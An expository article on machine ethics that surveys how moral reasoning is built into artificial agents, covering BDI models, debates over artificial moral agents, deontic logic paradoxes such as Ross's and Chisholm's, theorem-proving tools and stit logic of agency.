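# Machine ethics: building moral reasoning into artificial agents and testing it in simulations

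## Deciding what kind of moral agent to build, and for what purpose

Machine ethics is the study and construction of machines that take moral considerations into account in their own decisions. It is a smaller field related to AI ethics or robot ethics, which is about how people should design and use machines. In *Why Machine Ethics?*, Allen, Wallach and Smit (2006) describe the difference as a step from what people do with their computers to what the machines themselves do. For example, robot ethics covers whether a hospital should buy a care robot, while machine ethics covers what the robot should do when a patient refuses a pill and how to program it to do that.

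The philosopher Peter Danielson was already matching software agents with different moral strategies against each other in the early 1990s. According to *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (Poulsen, Byford and colleagues, 2019), the field took shape at a 2005 symposium of the AAAI, an American society for artificial intelligence research, where participants set out its philosophical foundations. Much of the literature concerns machines that will work among people, such as driverless cars. Another part builds moral agents as experiments, to learn about morality or moral theories. *SophoLab*, Vincent Wiegel's 2007 doctoral thesis at Delft University of Technology, presents a laboratory for this kind of philosophy, consisting of a method, a logic and software in which artificial agents interact.

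### What the experiments are for

Moral theories are written for human readers, who already know roughly what a promise is and which events count as harm. A computer does not, so a programmer who wants an agent to follow a theory must supply every concept and every step of reasoning. Wiegel expects the attempt to expose gaps that ordinary discussion passes over. In *How to build nice robots*, Stenseke (2025) notes that an agent can follow the seemingly simple principle "do no harm" only once somebody has settled what harm is and which actions and states of affairs amount to it.

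Another reason to experiment is that many moral situations involve a large number of people. Wiegel describes someone buying a house with a mortgage and a linked life insurance policy, and counts twenty people or groups of staff who handle the application, including a financial adviser, the employer who confirms the buyer's income, the insurer's physician, the laboratory that runs a blood test and the notary's assistant. They exchange four sets of information (personal, medical, and details of the loan and of the insurance), each subject to laws, company codes and moral rules. The rule that medical facts should reach only those who need them is easy to state, but it is much harder to work out what the bank's help desk may learn when it calls the insurer to ask why the policy is late. A simulation lets a researcher apply the rule to every exchange at once and look for unforeseen consequences.

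Wiegel's remaining purpose concerns machines that act on people's behalf. He imagines artificial relief workers in a flooded region, with too few supplies for everyone and no person available to decide who gets them. Before anyone relies on such a machine, its makers need to know what would make its behaviour trustworthy, which is safer to learn in a laboratory than during a real flood.

None of this lets a computer discover what is good. Wiegel is careful on this point because of G. E. Moore's objection that nobody can infer moral properties from natural facts. Suppose a philosopher prefers a theory because it produces more welfare than its rival. An experiment can check whether it does, at least under the modelled conditions, but cannot show that more welfare is morally better.

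### Moor's four grades of ethical agent

The term "moral machine" has many meanings, and most researchers sort them using a scale from the philosopher James Moor's *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (2009). Ethical impact agents are at the bottom of the scale. Their actions have moral consequences, whether or not anyone intended them. Moor's example is a digital watch that helps its owner arrive on time. Implicit ethical agents have moral considerations built into their design. A cash machine, for example, pays out the right amount because its makers programmed it to, although nothing in the program represents honesty. Explicit ethical agents, such as a robot that decides whom to help first after a hurricane, identify and process moral information about a variety of situations and work out what to do when principles conflict. Full ethical agents also have consciousness, intentionality and free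 will, and the standard example is a normal adult human.

Experiments focus on explicit ethical agents because a cash machine contains no moral reasoning to examine, and full ethical agents raise questions about machine consciousness that could delay the work indefinitely. Moor recommends explicit agents as a target because they are sophisticated enough to be philosophically interesting but not so sophisticated that they might never exist. Wiegel makes the same choice. The roboticist Alan Winfield adds that the steps on the scale are very uneven: a small one from impact to implicit agents, a much larger one to explicit agents, and a "huge gulf" between explicit and full agents.

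An explicit agent can be simple. *Making Moral Machines*, by Formosa and Ryan, describes a driverless car that, in an unavoidable crash, counts the pedestrians in each lane and swerves towards the smaller number because that maximises total happiness. The judgement is crude, but the program represents a moral principle and applies it to new situations. Formosa and Ryan therefore distinguish single-domain agents, which they think engineers could already build, from general-purpose ones. In 2009, Moor still called a sophisticated explicit agent futuristic. That remark looks dated now that large language models produce moral judgements, with arguments, on almost any case a user describes, though whether such a model acts for the reasons it gives is a separate question.

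### Beliefs, desires, intentions and other agents

A researcher building an explicit agent needs some account of how the agent gets from information to action. Wiegel uses the belief-desire-intention (BDI) model, which comes from Michael Bratman's philosophy of action. Beliefs are what the agent takes to be true, including what it expects its actions to bring about. Desires are the outcomes it favours, which may conflict. Intentions are the goals or courses of action it has committed to.

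A woman has to be at the dentist by nine. She believes that it is raining, that the walk takes forty minutes and that a bus leaves at 8:20. She wants to stay dry and to save the fare, but she cannot do both. She decides to take the bus, and catching it becomes her intention. She then stops comparing the bus with the walk and starts looking for her travel card. If she sees on her phone that the bus is not running, one of her beliefs changes and she has to think again. Committing to an intention in this way saves effort, which matters to any agent with limited time and computing power.

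In a BDI program, beliefs are stored data, desires are goals, and plans are sequences of actions that can achieve a goal. The program forms an intention when it selects a plan. These mental terms need not imply that the program has a mind. Moor borrows the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea of the "intentional stance", in which people predict and explain what a complicated program does as if it had beliefs and goals, without supposing that it really does.

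Wiegel admits that the model leans towards internalism, the view that believing something to be good is connected with being moved to do it. The model also has no separate place for obligation. If the woman had promised to wait at home for a neighbour's parcel, it could record only the promise, as a belief, or her wish to keep it, as a desire. Wiegel therefore adds operators for obligation and action.

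A single agent can show what a moral theory requires of one person. Researchers use multi-agent simulations to see what happens when many people follow the theory. In these programs, artificial agents share an environment and respond to each other. The experimenter sets each agent's information, goals and abilities. Each agent then repeatedly assesses its situation, chooses an action and carries it out, which changes the situation for the others. The program records the results. The experimenter can then change one setting, such as the number of agents who keep their promises, and run the simulation again. In Danielson's contests, some moral strategies turned out to be impossible to carry out as a procedure, a problem that had gone unnoticed when they existed only on paper.

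Wiegel compares the software agent to a laboratory rat, which medical researchers can learn from even though it is not a human patient. The comparison is a little generous, because a rat shares much of a patient's biology whether or not the experimenter understands it, while a program contains only what somebody put there. Wiegel's considered claim, that computer models are far too weak to capture everyday moral life but strong enough to capture philosophical theories, is more modest and easier to defend.

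### Writing the morality in, or letting the agent learn it

*Artificial Morality* (Allen, Smit and Wallach, 2005) sorts the ways of giving an agent morality into top-down, bottom-up and hybrid approaches, and discusses the different standards of success that suit each.

A top-down designer writes a moral theory or a set of rules directly into the program. A utilitarian agent might calculate the expected welfare from each option and choose the one with the highest. A Kantian agent might test whether everyone could act on the same principle without contradiction. This approach gives experimenters a great deal of control, because they can alter one rule, leave everything else alone and see what changes. They can also inspect the agent's reasoning. *A qualified defense of top-down approaches in machine ethics* bases its case on predictable behaviour and decisions that people can scrutinise. Wiegel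 cautions that a system of rules can still behave unpredictably, and this seems especially likely once many agents interact.

Top-down agents can handle only a limited range of situations. Allen and colleagues point out that philosophers' principles often recommend incompatible actions, or none at all, and that some principles cannot be computed because the consequences of an action have no natural end. An agent that works from fixed constraints behaves acceptably only in the kinds of situation its designers predicted. This is a serious fault in a product, but for an experimenter testing whether a theory is complete, the point at which the agent gets stuck may be the most useful result.

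Bottom-up designers start from cases. They might train a neural network on situations that experts or members of the public have judged right or wrong, or let behaviour evolve by copying and varying the more successful agents. The agent can then respond to situations that nobody listed in advance, though not necessarily well. Allen and colleagues note that upbringing does not reliably produce moral people, and wonder why it should work better on machines. Designers control the agent only indirectly, by choosing examples or rewards, and a trained network contains no readable statement of the rule it follows. Such an agent is useful for studying whether moral behaviour can be learned. It is poorly suited to finding out what a particular theory requires, since it may reach the expected answers in a way unrelated to the theory.

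Hybrid agents combine written principles with learning. Formosa and Ryan cite the roboticist Ronald Arkin's design for military robots, in which the laws of war act as fixed constraints and a separate module adjusts them after the robot has acted, but only to make them stricter. Michael and Susan Leigh Anderson, a computer scientist and a philosopher, gave their medical programs a list of duties and had them learn from expert judgements how to weigh one duty against another. The experimenter can read and control the principles, while the learned part lets the agent handle more situations. However, mistakes are harder to trace, because the fault may lie in a principle, in the examples or in how the two combine.

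### Are the purposes good enough?

In *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents*, the Delft ethicists van Wynsberghe and Robbins (2018) examine the usual reasons for building moral machines and find them all weak. If the aim is to prevent harm, they argue, engineers should make machines safe without giving them moral reasoning, as they do when they put a sensor on a lift door. On trust, they quote Wiegel's earlier paper, *Building blocks for artificial moral agents*, which gives greater confidence in autonomous agents as one of its aims. They reply that people trust other people but only rely on machines. They also find it inconsistent to say that robots are too unpredictable to do without morality and that the public should trust them.

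Their most important objection for experimental work is to the hope that building moral machines will help us understand morality better. They say that ethical theories have little to do with how people reason. Studies in moral psychology have found that emotion, evolutionary history and irrelevant details of a situation all shape moral judgement, so they conclude that a machine built on an ethical theory will not help anyone understand human morality.

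Formosa and Ryan answer that psychology need not be the only way to learn about morality. Philosophers have long disagreed about whether an algorithm could capture morality, and trying to write one is a reasonable way to make progress. They also cite the Andersons' claim that their program MedEthEx extracted from expert judgements a principle of medical ethics that nobody had stated before. Formosa and Ryan concede that people might have found the principle without a machine, but argue that this was not certain. The example is weak evidence because it is a single case reported by the program's own builders.

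A better defence is that Van Wynsberghe and Robbins are talking about how people reason, while Wiegel's experiments mostly concern a theory's content and consequences. A theory can be incomplete, or have surprising results when a thousand agents adopt it, even if no human has ever reasoned that way. The objection does hold against anyone who treats an artificial agent as a stand-in for human moral thinking.

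Formosa and Ryan concede more on trust. A simple bomb explodes when someone drops it, but a weapon that won't attack if it detects a child is harder to predict, so adding moral reasoning can lower one sort of trust while raising another. They conclude that trust counts neither for nor against moral machines in general. Researchers can still investigate Wiegel's purpose by experiment, but they can't assume the answer. Formosa and Ryan resist the argument from safety more firmly. A robot nurse with fewer doses than patients has to choose whose safety to put first, and that is a moral choice however safe engineers make the robot.

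The practical disagreement is narrower than the papers' titles suggest. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins call for a moratorium on selling robots that supposedly reason ethically, but explicitly leave academics free to study them. Winfield, writing in the collection by Poulsen and colleagues, doubts that it is wise to use moral agents in the real world, but builds them to find out whether a computer can model moral behaviour at all. Stenseke thinks the order of the questions is part of the problem, because nobody can properly judge whether moral machines are desirable without some idea of what kinds are possible. He argues that critics who wait for a full justification before anyone builds one may be attacking an imaginary machine. He still accepts much of the criticism, especially where builders program an ethical theory but ignore the knowledge and mental abilities a person would need to apply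 it.

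## Adding obligations to beliefs, desires and intentions

Suppose a mortgage adviser's software agent has access to a client's medical file. It believes that opening the file would harm the client, and it wants to avoid harm. It also wants to close the sale today, and the file would help. The belief-desire-intention (BDI) model can represent the agent's beliefs, desires and decision, but not that opening the file is forbidden regardless of what the agent wants.

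### Could a norm be just another desire?

One approach adds no separate category for obligations and treats a norm as another desire or goal. A moral agent is then one for which doing the right thing is among its desires. This appeals to programmers because a BDI program already turns goals into plans, whereas an obligation that is only stored in memory doesn't make the agent do anything.

An agent can behave wrongly when its desire to be moral is weaker than its other desires. Suppose the mortgage agent gives a weight of 2 to keeping medical files private and a weight of 5 to closing the sale. It will open the file. In the model, this is no more an error than skipping lunch to finish a letter, because the agent acted on its stronger desire. The programmer could make the agent behave well by raising the weight on privacy to 1,000, but the model still wouldn't represent the reason for that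 weight, which is that opening the file is forbidden.

Treating norms as desires also prevents experimenters from counting violations. If one agent has a weight of 2 and another a weight of 1,000, most people would say that the same rule applies to both and that one of them breaks it. But if norms are desires, the two agents have different norms.

A defender of the view could store "opening the file is forbidden" as a belief and keep the desire to comply separate. This works, and Wiegel's software does something similar. It has no separate component for obligation, so he builds one out of beliefs, goals and plans. However, somebody still has to define what follows from "forbidden", including what counts as complying. The strength of the desire only affects whether the agent complies.

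### Standard deontic logic

Deontic logic is the logic of what is obligatory, permitted and forbidden. McNamara and Prakken's *Introduction* says it began as an academic discipline with a 1951 paper by Georg Henrik von Wright, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) traces the comparison between obligation and necessity to tenth-century Islamic thought.

The basic operator is O. If A stands for "John stops at the red light", OA means that it is obligatory that John stops. Two definitions supply the other operators, with ¬ standing for "not":

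- PA = ¬O¬A. Something is permitted if there is no obligation to the contrary.
- FA = O¬A. Something is forbidden if its opposite is obligatory.

Standard deontic logic adds three principles to ordinary propositional logic:

- O(A → B) → (OA → OB). If it is obligatory that A leads to B, and A is obligatory, then B is obligatory too.
- OA → PA. Whatever is obligatory is permitted. By the definition of P, this amounts to OA → ¬O¬A, so no two obligations can contradict each other.
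- If A is a theorem of the logic, so is OA.

The rule about theorems oddly makes it obligatory that it either rains or does not rain. According to the encyclopedia, logicians keep the rule mainly for convenience, because it places deontic logic in a well-studied family of modal logics.

The usual interpretation uses possible worlds, which are complete ways things could be. Relative to any world, some worlds are acceptable, meaning that everybody in them does what is obligatory. OA is true if A holds in all the acceptable worlds, PA if A holds in at least one, and FA if A holds in none. There is always at least one acceptable world, so OA implies PA. The actual world need not be acceptable, so OA and ¬A can both be true. The mortgage agent's breach, which the desire model could not represent, can therefore be written as OA ∧ ¬A, where A means that the agent leaves the file closed.

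### Obligation, knowledge and action together

Standard deontic logic describes what ought to be the case, but many rules about information also concern who knows something and who acts. Van den Hoven and Lokhorst (2002), in *Deontic Logic and Computer-Supported Computer Ethics*, found obligation, knowledge and action in debates about privacy, intellectual property and access to information. For example, a duty to prevent people from believing falsehoods combines an obligation, an action and a belief.

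Their deontic epistemic action logic (DEAL) therefore combines the obligation operator O with operators for knowledge, belief and action. K_i A means that agent i knows that A, and B_i A means that i believes that A. K_i A implies A, but B_i A does not, because a belief can be false. The "sees to it that" operator, written [i stit A], means that i brings A about.

The operators can be nested. O[i stit ∀x K_x A] means that i ought to see to it that everybody knows A. For example, a manufacturer ought to see to it that everybody knows its brakes are faulty. Another formula, ¬(P[i stit A] → ∀x P[x stit A]), means that permission for one agent does not imply permission for all. In the mortgage case, the insurer's physician may open the medical file, but the help desk may not.

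DEAL is closer to a vocabulary than to a finished logic. Van den Hoven and Lokhorst give axioms for each group of operators but none for how the groups interact, and they note that logicians had hardly studied formulas that mix operators from different groups.

Wiegel takes over this vocabulary and illustrates it with a sample rule:

B_i(G(A)) → O[i stit A]

Here i is an agent and A is a state of affairs, such as the client having a copy of the insurance policy. G(A) means that A is morally good, and B_i(G(A)) means that i believes this. The arrow means "if ... then". The expression [i stit A] means that i sees to it that A holds, and O means that this is obligatory. In this example, the formula means that if the agent believes it would be good for the client to have a copy, the agent ought to see to it that the client gets one.

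Under this rule, an agent's duties do not depend on its desires, but they do depend on its beliefs. An agent that cares little about its clients has the same duty as one that cares a great deal, while an agent that mistakenly thinks it good to publish a client's medical file acquires a duty to publish it. The rule also turns every good deed into a duty, so an agent cannot be more generous than morality requires, and it gives incompatible duties to an agent that believes two incompatible things to be good. Wiegel offers the rule only as a demonstration and does not claim that it is true or that an artificial agent should have it.

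### Post the letter or burn it

The axioms look harmless, but they have consequences that few people would accept. The legal philosopher Alf Ross published one of the best-known examples in 1941. Somebody ought to post a letter. Let p stand for posting it and q for burning it:

1. p → (p or q). This is a truth of ordinary logic.
2. O(p → (p or q)). The rule about theorems makes it obligatory.
3. Op → O(p or q). This follows by the axiom that distributes O over "if ... then".
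4. Op. The person ought to post the letter.
5. O(p or q). Therefore the person ought to post the letter or burn it.

Burning the letter would fulfil this last obligation. A defender of the logic can reply that the original duty to post the letter still stands, so burning it is still wrong. The reply is reasonable if whoever applies the logic considers every duty. But a program that turned each derived obligation into a separate goal could burn the letter and mark one of its goals as achieved.

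The same steps produce an obligation for anything that logically follows from a duty, and some of these obligations are harder to defend. In DEAL, K_i A (agent i knows that A) implies A, so if a physician ought to know that a patient has cancer, it follows that the patient ought to have cancer.

Conditional deontic logics replace OA with O(A|C), "A is obligatory given C". In the usual version, this is true if A holds in the best of the worlds where C holds. Ross's inference is still valid in this version, because any world in which somebody posts the letter is also one in which they post it or burn it. To block the inference, a logic has to restrict weakening, the step from a duty to its logical consequences. The drawback is that people rely on this step all the time. For example, a nurse who ought to wash her hands and put on gloves can infer that she ought to wash her hands.

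Defeasible logics, in which new information can overturn a conclusion, do not help by themselves either, because there is no new information about the letter. Some rule-based systems of this kind avoid the problem by limiting what can be obligatory. Pardo, van der Torre and Yu, in *Advanced Intelligent Systems and Reasoning*, describe a deontic version of answer set programming, a method in which a solver looks for sets of conclusions that fit a list of rules. Their version treats "Op" as a label for a simple proposition p, so users cannot attach an obligation to "p or q". The drawback is that this also rules out DEAL's nested formulas.

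### Duties that arise from broken duties

Many moral and legal rules say what to do after somebody has done wrong. The philosopher Roderick Chisholm showed in 1963 that standard deontic logic cannot handle them. Bringsjord, Arkoudas and Bello (2006), in *Toward a General Logicist Methodology for Engineering Ethically Correct Robots*, retell his puzzle in a hospital, with s for "Jones performs lifesaving surgery" and t for "Jones tells the patient that he will":

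1. Os. Jones ought to perform the surgery.
2. O(s → t). It ought to be that if Jones performs it, he tells the patient.
3. ¬s → O¬t. If Jones does not perform it, he ought not to tell the patient that he will.
4. ¬s. Jones does not perform it.

This situation is possible, and something like it has probably happened. Yet (2) implies Os → Ot, which together with (1) implies Ot, so Jones ought to tell the patient. But (3) and (4) together imply O¬t, so he ought not to. These two conclusions are inconsistent under the axiom that rules out contradictory obligations.

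Rewriting the sentences doesn't help much. If (2) becomes s → Ot, it follows from (4), because in ordinary logic an "if" statement is true whenever its first part is false. If (3) becomes O(¬s → ¬t), it follows from (1) by weakening. Either change removes the contradiction but makes one of the sentences redundant. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* lists the independence of the sentences among the conditions that such attempts can violate.

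Conditional logic handles this case better. Suppose the best worlds are those where Jones operates and tells the patient, and the next best are those where he does neither. Then Jones ought to operate (Os), ought to tell the patient if he operates (O(t|s)), and ought not to tell the patient if he doesn't (O(¬t|¬s)). These obligations remain consistent when Jones fails to operate.

It is hard to derive an instruction from these conditional duties. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *A Bit More on Chisholm's Paradox* notes that the contradiction depends on two ways of detaching an obligation from its condition. In deontic detachment, Jones ought to operate, and ought to tell the patient if he does, so he ought to tell the patient. In factual detachment, Jones is not operating, and ought to stay silent if he isn't, so he ought to stay silent. A logic that allows both without restriction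 brings back the contradiction. Dropping factual detachment leaves Jones with no unconditional instruction suited to what he has actually done, while dropping deontic detachment prevents a conscientious surgeon from planning ahead based on duties she has yet to carry out. A University of Georgia dissertation, *Deontic Logic with Defeasible Detachment* (1995), concluded that neither kind of system could justify the rule it left out.

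Another approach is to attach times to obligations. Jones ought to tell the patient while he can still operate, and ought to stay silent once he can't. This works for the hospital case but not for every case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Deontic Logic* describes Prakken and Sergot's example of a housing community that forbids dogs but requires a warning sign if there is a dog. One resident has a dog. The ban and the duty to put up a sign apply at the same moment, so times cannot separate them.

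In a defeasible logic, the duty to stay silent can override the duty to tell. But if the logic also treats the duty Jones broke as overridden, it no longer shows that he did wrong. Having to save a drowning child excuses someone from keeping a lunch appointment, but Jones has no such excuse. Designers therefore have to distinguish exceptions from violations, especially in an experiment that counts violations.

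### Two duties that clash

Duties can conflict even when nobody has broken one. Pardo and colleagues imagine a smart speaker that has to follow norms from the law, its manufacturer and the people in the house. The household's norms require it to protect privacy and to report any threat it detects. It then detects a threat. Suppose that reporting the threat would reveal a private conversation, and let r stand for reporting it. The speaker then has the obligations Or and O¬r. By the axiom OA → ¬O¬A, Or implies ¬O¬r, which contradicts O¬r. In ordinary logic, any conclusion follows from a contradiction, so a theorem prover could derive that the speaker ought to unlock the front door.

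Dropping the axiom is not enough. Let d stand for unlocking the door. Weakening turns Or into O(r or d), as in Ross's paradox. Combining this with O¬r gives O(d and ¬r), and weakening this gives Od. Van der Torre and Tan analyse this derivation, which logicians call Van Fraassen's paradox. A ban on combining incompatible duties would not prevent it, since "r or d" and "not r" are compatible. Their remedy is to combine duties first and weaken them afterwards, never combining a duty that has already been weakened. This blocks the derivation of Od. Somebody who ought to attend a meeting or send a deputy, and ought not to attend, can still conclude that they ought to send a deputy, because the either-or duty was there from the start. The drawback is a more complicated logic in which some obligations can no longer serve as premises for others.

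In a conditional logic, the designer could write that the speaker generally ought not to report conversations, but ought to report them if there is a threat. These duties are consistent only because the designer has already decided that the threat matters more. Two opposed duties with the same condition still produce a contradiction.

Defeasible logic lets the speaker start with the privacy rule and withdraw that rule's conclusion when it learns of the threat. Again, somebody has to specify which rule takes priority. If neither does, the system may give no verdict, or several. The conclusions are also provisional, so a proof that an action is permitted may fail when the agent learns something new. Wiegel says he chose modal logic partly because such logics lack well-developed decision procedures, though he stresses that he isn't rejecting defeasible logic.

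Under certain conditions, deontic answer set programming can treat the same action as both obligatory and forbidden without failing. This helps designers find conflicts, but the agent still needs a way to choose between the duties when it acts.

### Specifying behaviour or proving it

How much these paradoxes matter depends on what the logic is for. Wiegel uses it to specify the required behaviour in formulas, which he then translates by hand into code for JACK, a commercial system for programming agents. In a proposition accompanying his thesis, he calls combined modal logics "excellent for modelling" the moral behaviour a designer wants, but not much help in programming it.

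His reasons are partly practical. No compiler could turn modal formulas into programs, and JACK could not accept them directly. He also cites the computer scientist Joseph Halpern's result that checking formulas in many common modal logics is PSPACE-complete, so the time required probably becomes impractically long in the worst cases. He also agrees with Halpern that people make decisions without formal logic and that robots may not need it either, even if it helps their designers to think clearly.

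Because Wiegel's agents don't derive anything from the formulas, Chisholm's puzzle cannot make them crash. But contradictory requirements can go unnoticed, and nothing guarantees that the code does what the formulas require. Van den Hoven and Lokhorst had been more hopeful. They admitted that the theorem provers of 2002 were extremely hard to use, but expected them to become good enough for most practical purposes.

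Bringsjord and colleagues propose that robots perform only actions that a machine can prove permissible in a deontic logic chosen by people. In their example, one robot looks after a patient on life support and could switch it off to obtain organs for five other people. A second robot looks after a patient in severe pain and could delay an expensive drug to save money. The researchers write four possible ethical codes, state how good or bad each combination of actions would be, and assume that the robots fulfil their obligations. In the best outcome, both patients get proper care, and the only code that guarantees this is the one that forbids both switching off the life support and delaying the drug.

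This is unsurprising because the code names the two correct actions and the researchers assume that the robots obey it. The result for the code that only forbids delaying the drug is more useful. Nothing in that code is objectionable, but the proof fails because the code gives no duty to the robot in charge of life support. Such an omission would be much harder to spot by eye in a code with hundreds of rules.

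Bringsjord and colleagues prefer proof to testing because a robot that behaves well in every test may still fail in the next case. However, a proof covers only what the formulas describe. A robot could kill a patient by mistaking one tube for another, and the proof would still be valid. They acknowledge that their method doesn't yet handle cases where a person has already broken a duty, which is why they discuss Chisholm. They also expect speed to be a problem, although they think provers can handle a particular workplace, which would need at most four million formulas. When the prover cannot produce an answer, the robot must stop and consult people.

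By 2013, Bringsjord's group had reported a working implementation of deontic logic for moral machines, though trying a different logic took a lot of programming. Saptawijaya and Pereira, in *Exploiting Logic Programming as a Computational Tool to Model Morality*, a paper for a workshop that year, still thought that researchers had proposed deontic logic for this purpose only rather abstractly, without working out its use in detail.

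The LogiKEy project set out to remove that obstacle. *Designing Normative Theories for Ethical and Legal Reasoning* (Benzmüller, Parent and van der Torre, 2019) translates deontic logics into higher-order logic, a very expressive language that already has good theorem provers. In standard deontic logic, OA ("A is obligatory") becomes the statement that A holds in every acceptable world. A prover such as Isabelle/HOL can then look for a proof, while its model finders look for a counterexample.

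LogiKEy separates the logic, the ethical or legal theory, and the application into three layers, so a researcher who enters Chisholm's four sentences and gets a contradiction can switch to a conditional logic, such as the logician Lennart Åqvist's system E, and run the example again. One case study applies this kind of reasoning to the EU's data protection regulation, which requires organisations to process personal data lawfully and to erase data they have processed unlawfully. Another formalises the philosopher Alan Gewirth's argument for a supreme moral principle, the "Principle of Generic Consistency".

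Benzmüller and colleagues also describe how an agent could use such a system as a separate ethical reasoner, which checks each action a planner suggests against the rules before the agent carries it out. The planner can be a neural network, because the reasoner needs only the proposed action as input. Higher-order logic is undecidable, meaning that no procedure can settle every question in it, but they report that this often does not hinder experiments. For research, this answers much of Wiegel's complaint about missing tools, but an agent that has to act within a second needs a stronger assurance that the reasoner will reach an answer in time.

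Later work has mostly tried to make the logics richer or the tools easier to use. Bringsjord's group moved to a "deontic cognitive event calculus". *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect* presents it as a modal logic with quantifiers, and *Logicist Machine Ethics Can Save Us* adds elements of conditional logic. Pardo and colleagues still find that tools for defeasible deontic logic lack standardisation and flexibility. They favour answer set programming partly because it already has efficient solvers, and the deontic version is no harder to compute than the ordinary one.

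## Stating which agent brings about what

If a blood test for a life insurance policy reveals a health problem, the applicant ought to know. Standard deontic logic can express this as OA, where A means that the applicant knows the result. But the insurer's physician, the laboratory and the applicant's own doctor could each tell the applicant, and OA doesn't specify which of them must. If none of them does, an experimenter who counts violations can record one but can't attribute it to a particular agent.

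Intentions do not fill this gap. A doctor may intend to inform a patient and send a letter that never arrives. Another doctor may leave the result on a screen where the patient can see it, and so inform him without intending to. Wiegel instead uses DEAL's "sees to it that" operator to write the physician's duty:

Physician(y, x) → O[y stit K_x A]

If y is x's physician, y ought to see to it that x knows A, where A is any fact about x's health. The duty now belongs to a specific agent, the physician. According to van den Hoven and Lokhorst, stit theorists think statements about obligation usually have the form O[i stit A], because they mostly concern what agents do rather than how things should be.

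### Choices as groups of histories

The usual semantics for stit comes from the logician Nuel Belnap and colleagues. It starts with a tree of moments, each with a single past and a branching future. A history is one complete path through the tree, representing one way everything could turn out. Several histories can pass through the same moment, so the truth of a statement about the future depends on the history as well as the moment.

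At any moment, the choices open to an agent divide the histories into groups that do not overlap. Choosing one rules out every history outside its group, but chance and other people determine which history inside the group comes about.

Suppose that on Monday a physician can either tell a patient the result in person or post a letter. Let A mean that the patient will know the result by Friday.

| History | Physician's choice | What happens | A |
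|---|---|---|---|
| h1 | Tells the patient | The patient accepts the result | True |
| h2 | Tells the patient | The patient asks for another test | True |
| h3 | Posts a letter | The letter arrives | True |
| h4 | Posts a letter | The letter goes missing | False |

The formula [i stit A] is true at a moment and history if A is true on every history in the group that i chooses there. On h1, the physician sees to it that the patient knows, because the patient also knows on h2, the other history in the chosen group. On h3, the patient knows, but the physician does not see to it, because the same choice could have led to h4, where the patient does not know.

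The semantics describes an action only by what it guarantees. A program also needs the steps, which Wiegel's software stores as plans.

### Making a difference, and refraining

This definition has the odd consequence that the physician sees to it that seven is a prime number, because if A is true on every history, any choice guarantees it. Ruhr University Bochum's *Session 9*, part of a course on stit logic, gives the natural objection that an agent who had no choice in the matter did not really see to it.

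Horty and Belnap's *The deliberative stit* (1995) adds a condition. The agent's choice must guarantee A, and there must be another history through the same moment on which A is false. With ◇ for "on at least one history through this moment", the definition is:

[i dstit A] = [i stit A] ∧ ◇¬A

DEAL's operator excludes logical truths too, through an axiom that nobody sees to it that a tautology holds.

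The extra condition also helps with the earlier paradox, in which a duty to know that a patient has cancer implied that the patient ought to have it. Naming an agent does not remove the paradox, because a duty to see to it that the patient knows he has cancer has the same implication. Van Berkel and Lyon's *A Neutral Temporal Deontic STIT Logic* (2019) defines a deliberative ought, which applies only to matters that are not yet settled. The physician cannot change whether the patient has cancer, so she has no deliberative duty to bring it about. She can still have a duty to tell him, because whether he finds out is not yet settled.

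Stit can also distinguish several ways of not doing something:

- ¬[i dstit A] means that i does not see to it that A. This is true of anyone who has no influence over A.
- [i dstit ¬A] means that i sees to it that A is false, for example by preventing it.
- [i dstit ¬[i dstit A]] means that i refrains from seeing to it that A.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Deontic Logic* gives von Wright's alternative account of refraining, in which the agent can bring something about but does not. In Horty's logic the two accounts are equivalent. All histories in a choice group agree on whether the agent sees to it that A, so if she chooses a group where she does not see to it that A, her choice guarantees that she does not. The deliberative condition also requires that she could have chosen a group where she does.

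These distinctions matter for rules about information. A help desk that must not disclose a medical file has the duty O¬[i dstit A], but not necessarily the duty O[i dstit ¬A], which would require it to stop everyone else from disclosing the file.

The formal sense of refraining is wider than the ordinary one because the formula does not represent the agent's purpose. Even if the physician who posts a letter is doing her best to inform the patient, she formally refrains from seeing to it that he knows, because she could have told him in person.

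### Does the gambler have a duty to gamble?

In *Agency and Deontic Logic* (2001), the logician John Horty argues that "i ought to see to it that A" does not mean the same as "it ought to be that i sees to it that A". He gives each history a number for its value, and "it ought to be that A" is true if A holds on all the best histories.

This works in some cases. Ruhr University Bochum's *Session 10* (2019) considers the sentence "Albert ought to win the medal". If the best history is one where he wins, then it ought to be that he wins. But if he can only train hard and hope, none of his choices guarantees a win, so it is false that it ought to be that he sees to it that he wins.

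Horty's gambling example causes more trouble. An agent has 5 dollars and can either keep them or gamble them. *Multiagent Deontic Logic and its Challenges from a Normative Systems Perspective* (Pigozzi and van der Torre, 2017) gives each choice two possible histories. Gambling leads to h1, worth 10 dollars, or h2, worth nothing. Keeping the money leads to h3 or h4, both worth 5 dollars. Let G mean that the agent gambles.

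1. The best history is h1.
2. G is true on both h1 and h2, which make up the whole choice group, so [i stit G] is true on h1.
3. Therefore O[i stit G] is true. It ought to be that the agent sees to it that it gambles.

Few people would say that the agent ought to gamble. The argument also leaves out the odds, so its conclusion would be the same even if the chance of winning were one in a million.

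The mistake is to judge an action by its best possible history when the agent can choose only the whole group of histories the action allows. Horty's solution, which appeared earlier in *Agency and obligation* (1996), borrows dominance from decision theory. One action is at least as good as another if each of its histories is at least as good as each of the other's. It is strictly better if, in addition, the reverse does not hold. An action is optimal if no available action is strictly better. Horty introduces a separate operator, ⊙, for what an agent ought to do. When the agent has finitely many choices, ⊙[i stit A] is true if every optimal action guarantees A.

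Neither gambling nor keeping the money is at least as good as the other, because gambling can yield 0 or 10 and keeping the money yields 5. Both actions are therefore optimal. One guarantees G and the other guarantees ¬G, so the agent has no duty to gamble and no duty not to.

If not betting guaranteed the agent 10 dollars, and betting still led to either 10 dollars or nothing, not betting would be strictly better and the agent ought not to gamble. The "ought to be" formula misses this duty because the histories in which the agent bets and wins are still among the best.

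Horty compares an agent's actions separately for each combination of the other agents' choices. In the Bochum course, a student can study or slack while an administrator chooses a strict or a lenient examiner. Studying is better than slacking with either examiner, so the student ought to study, even though slacking with the lenient examiner may turn out better than studying with the strict one.

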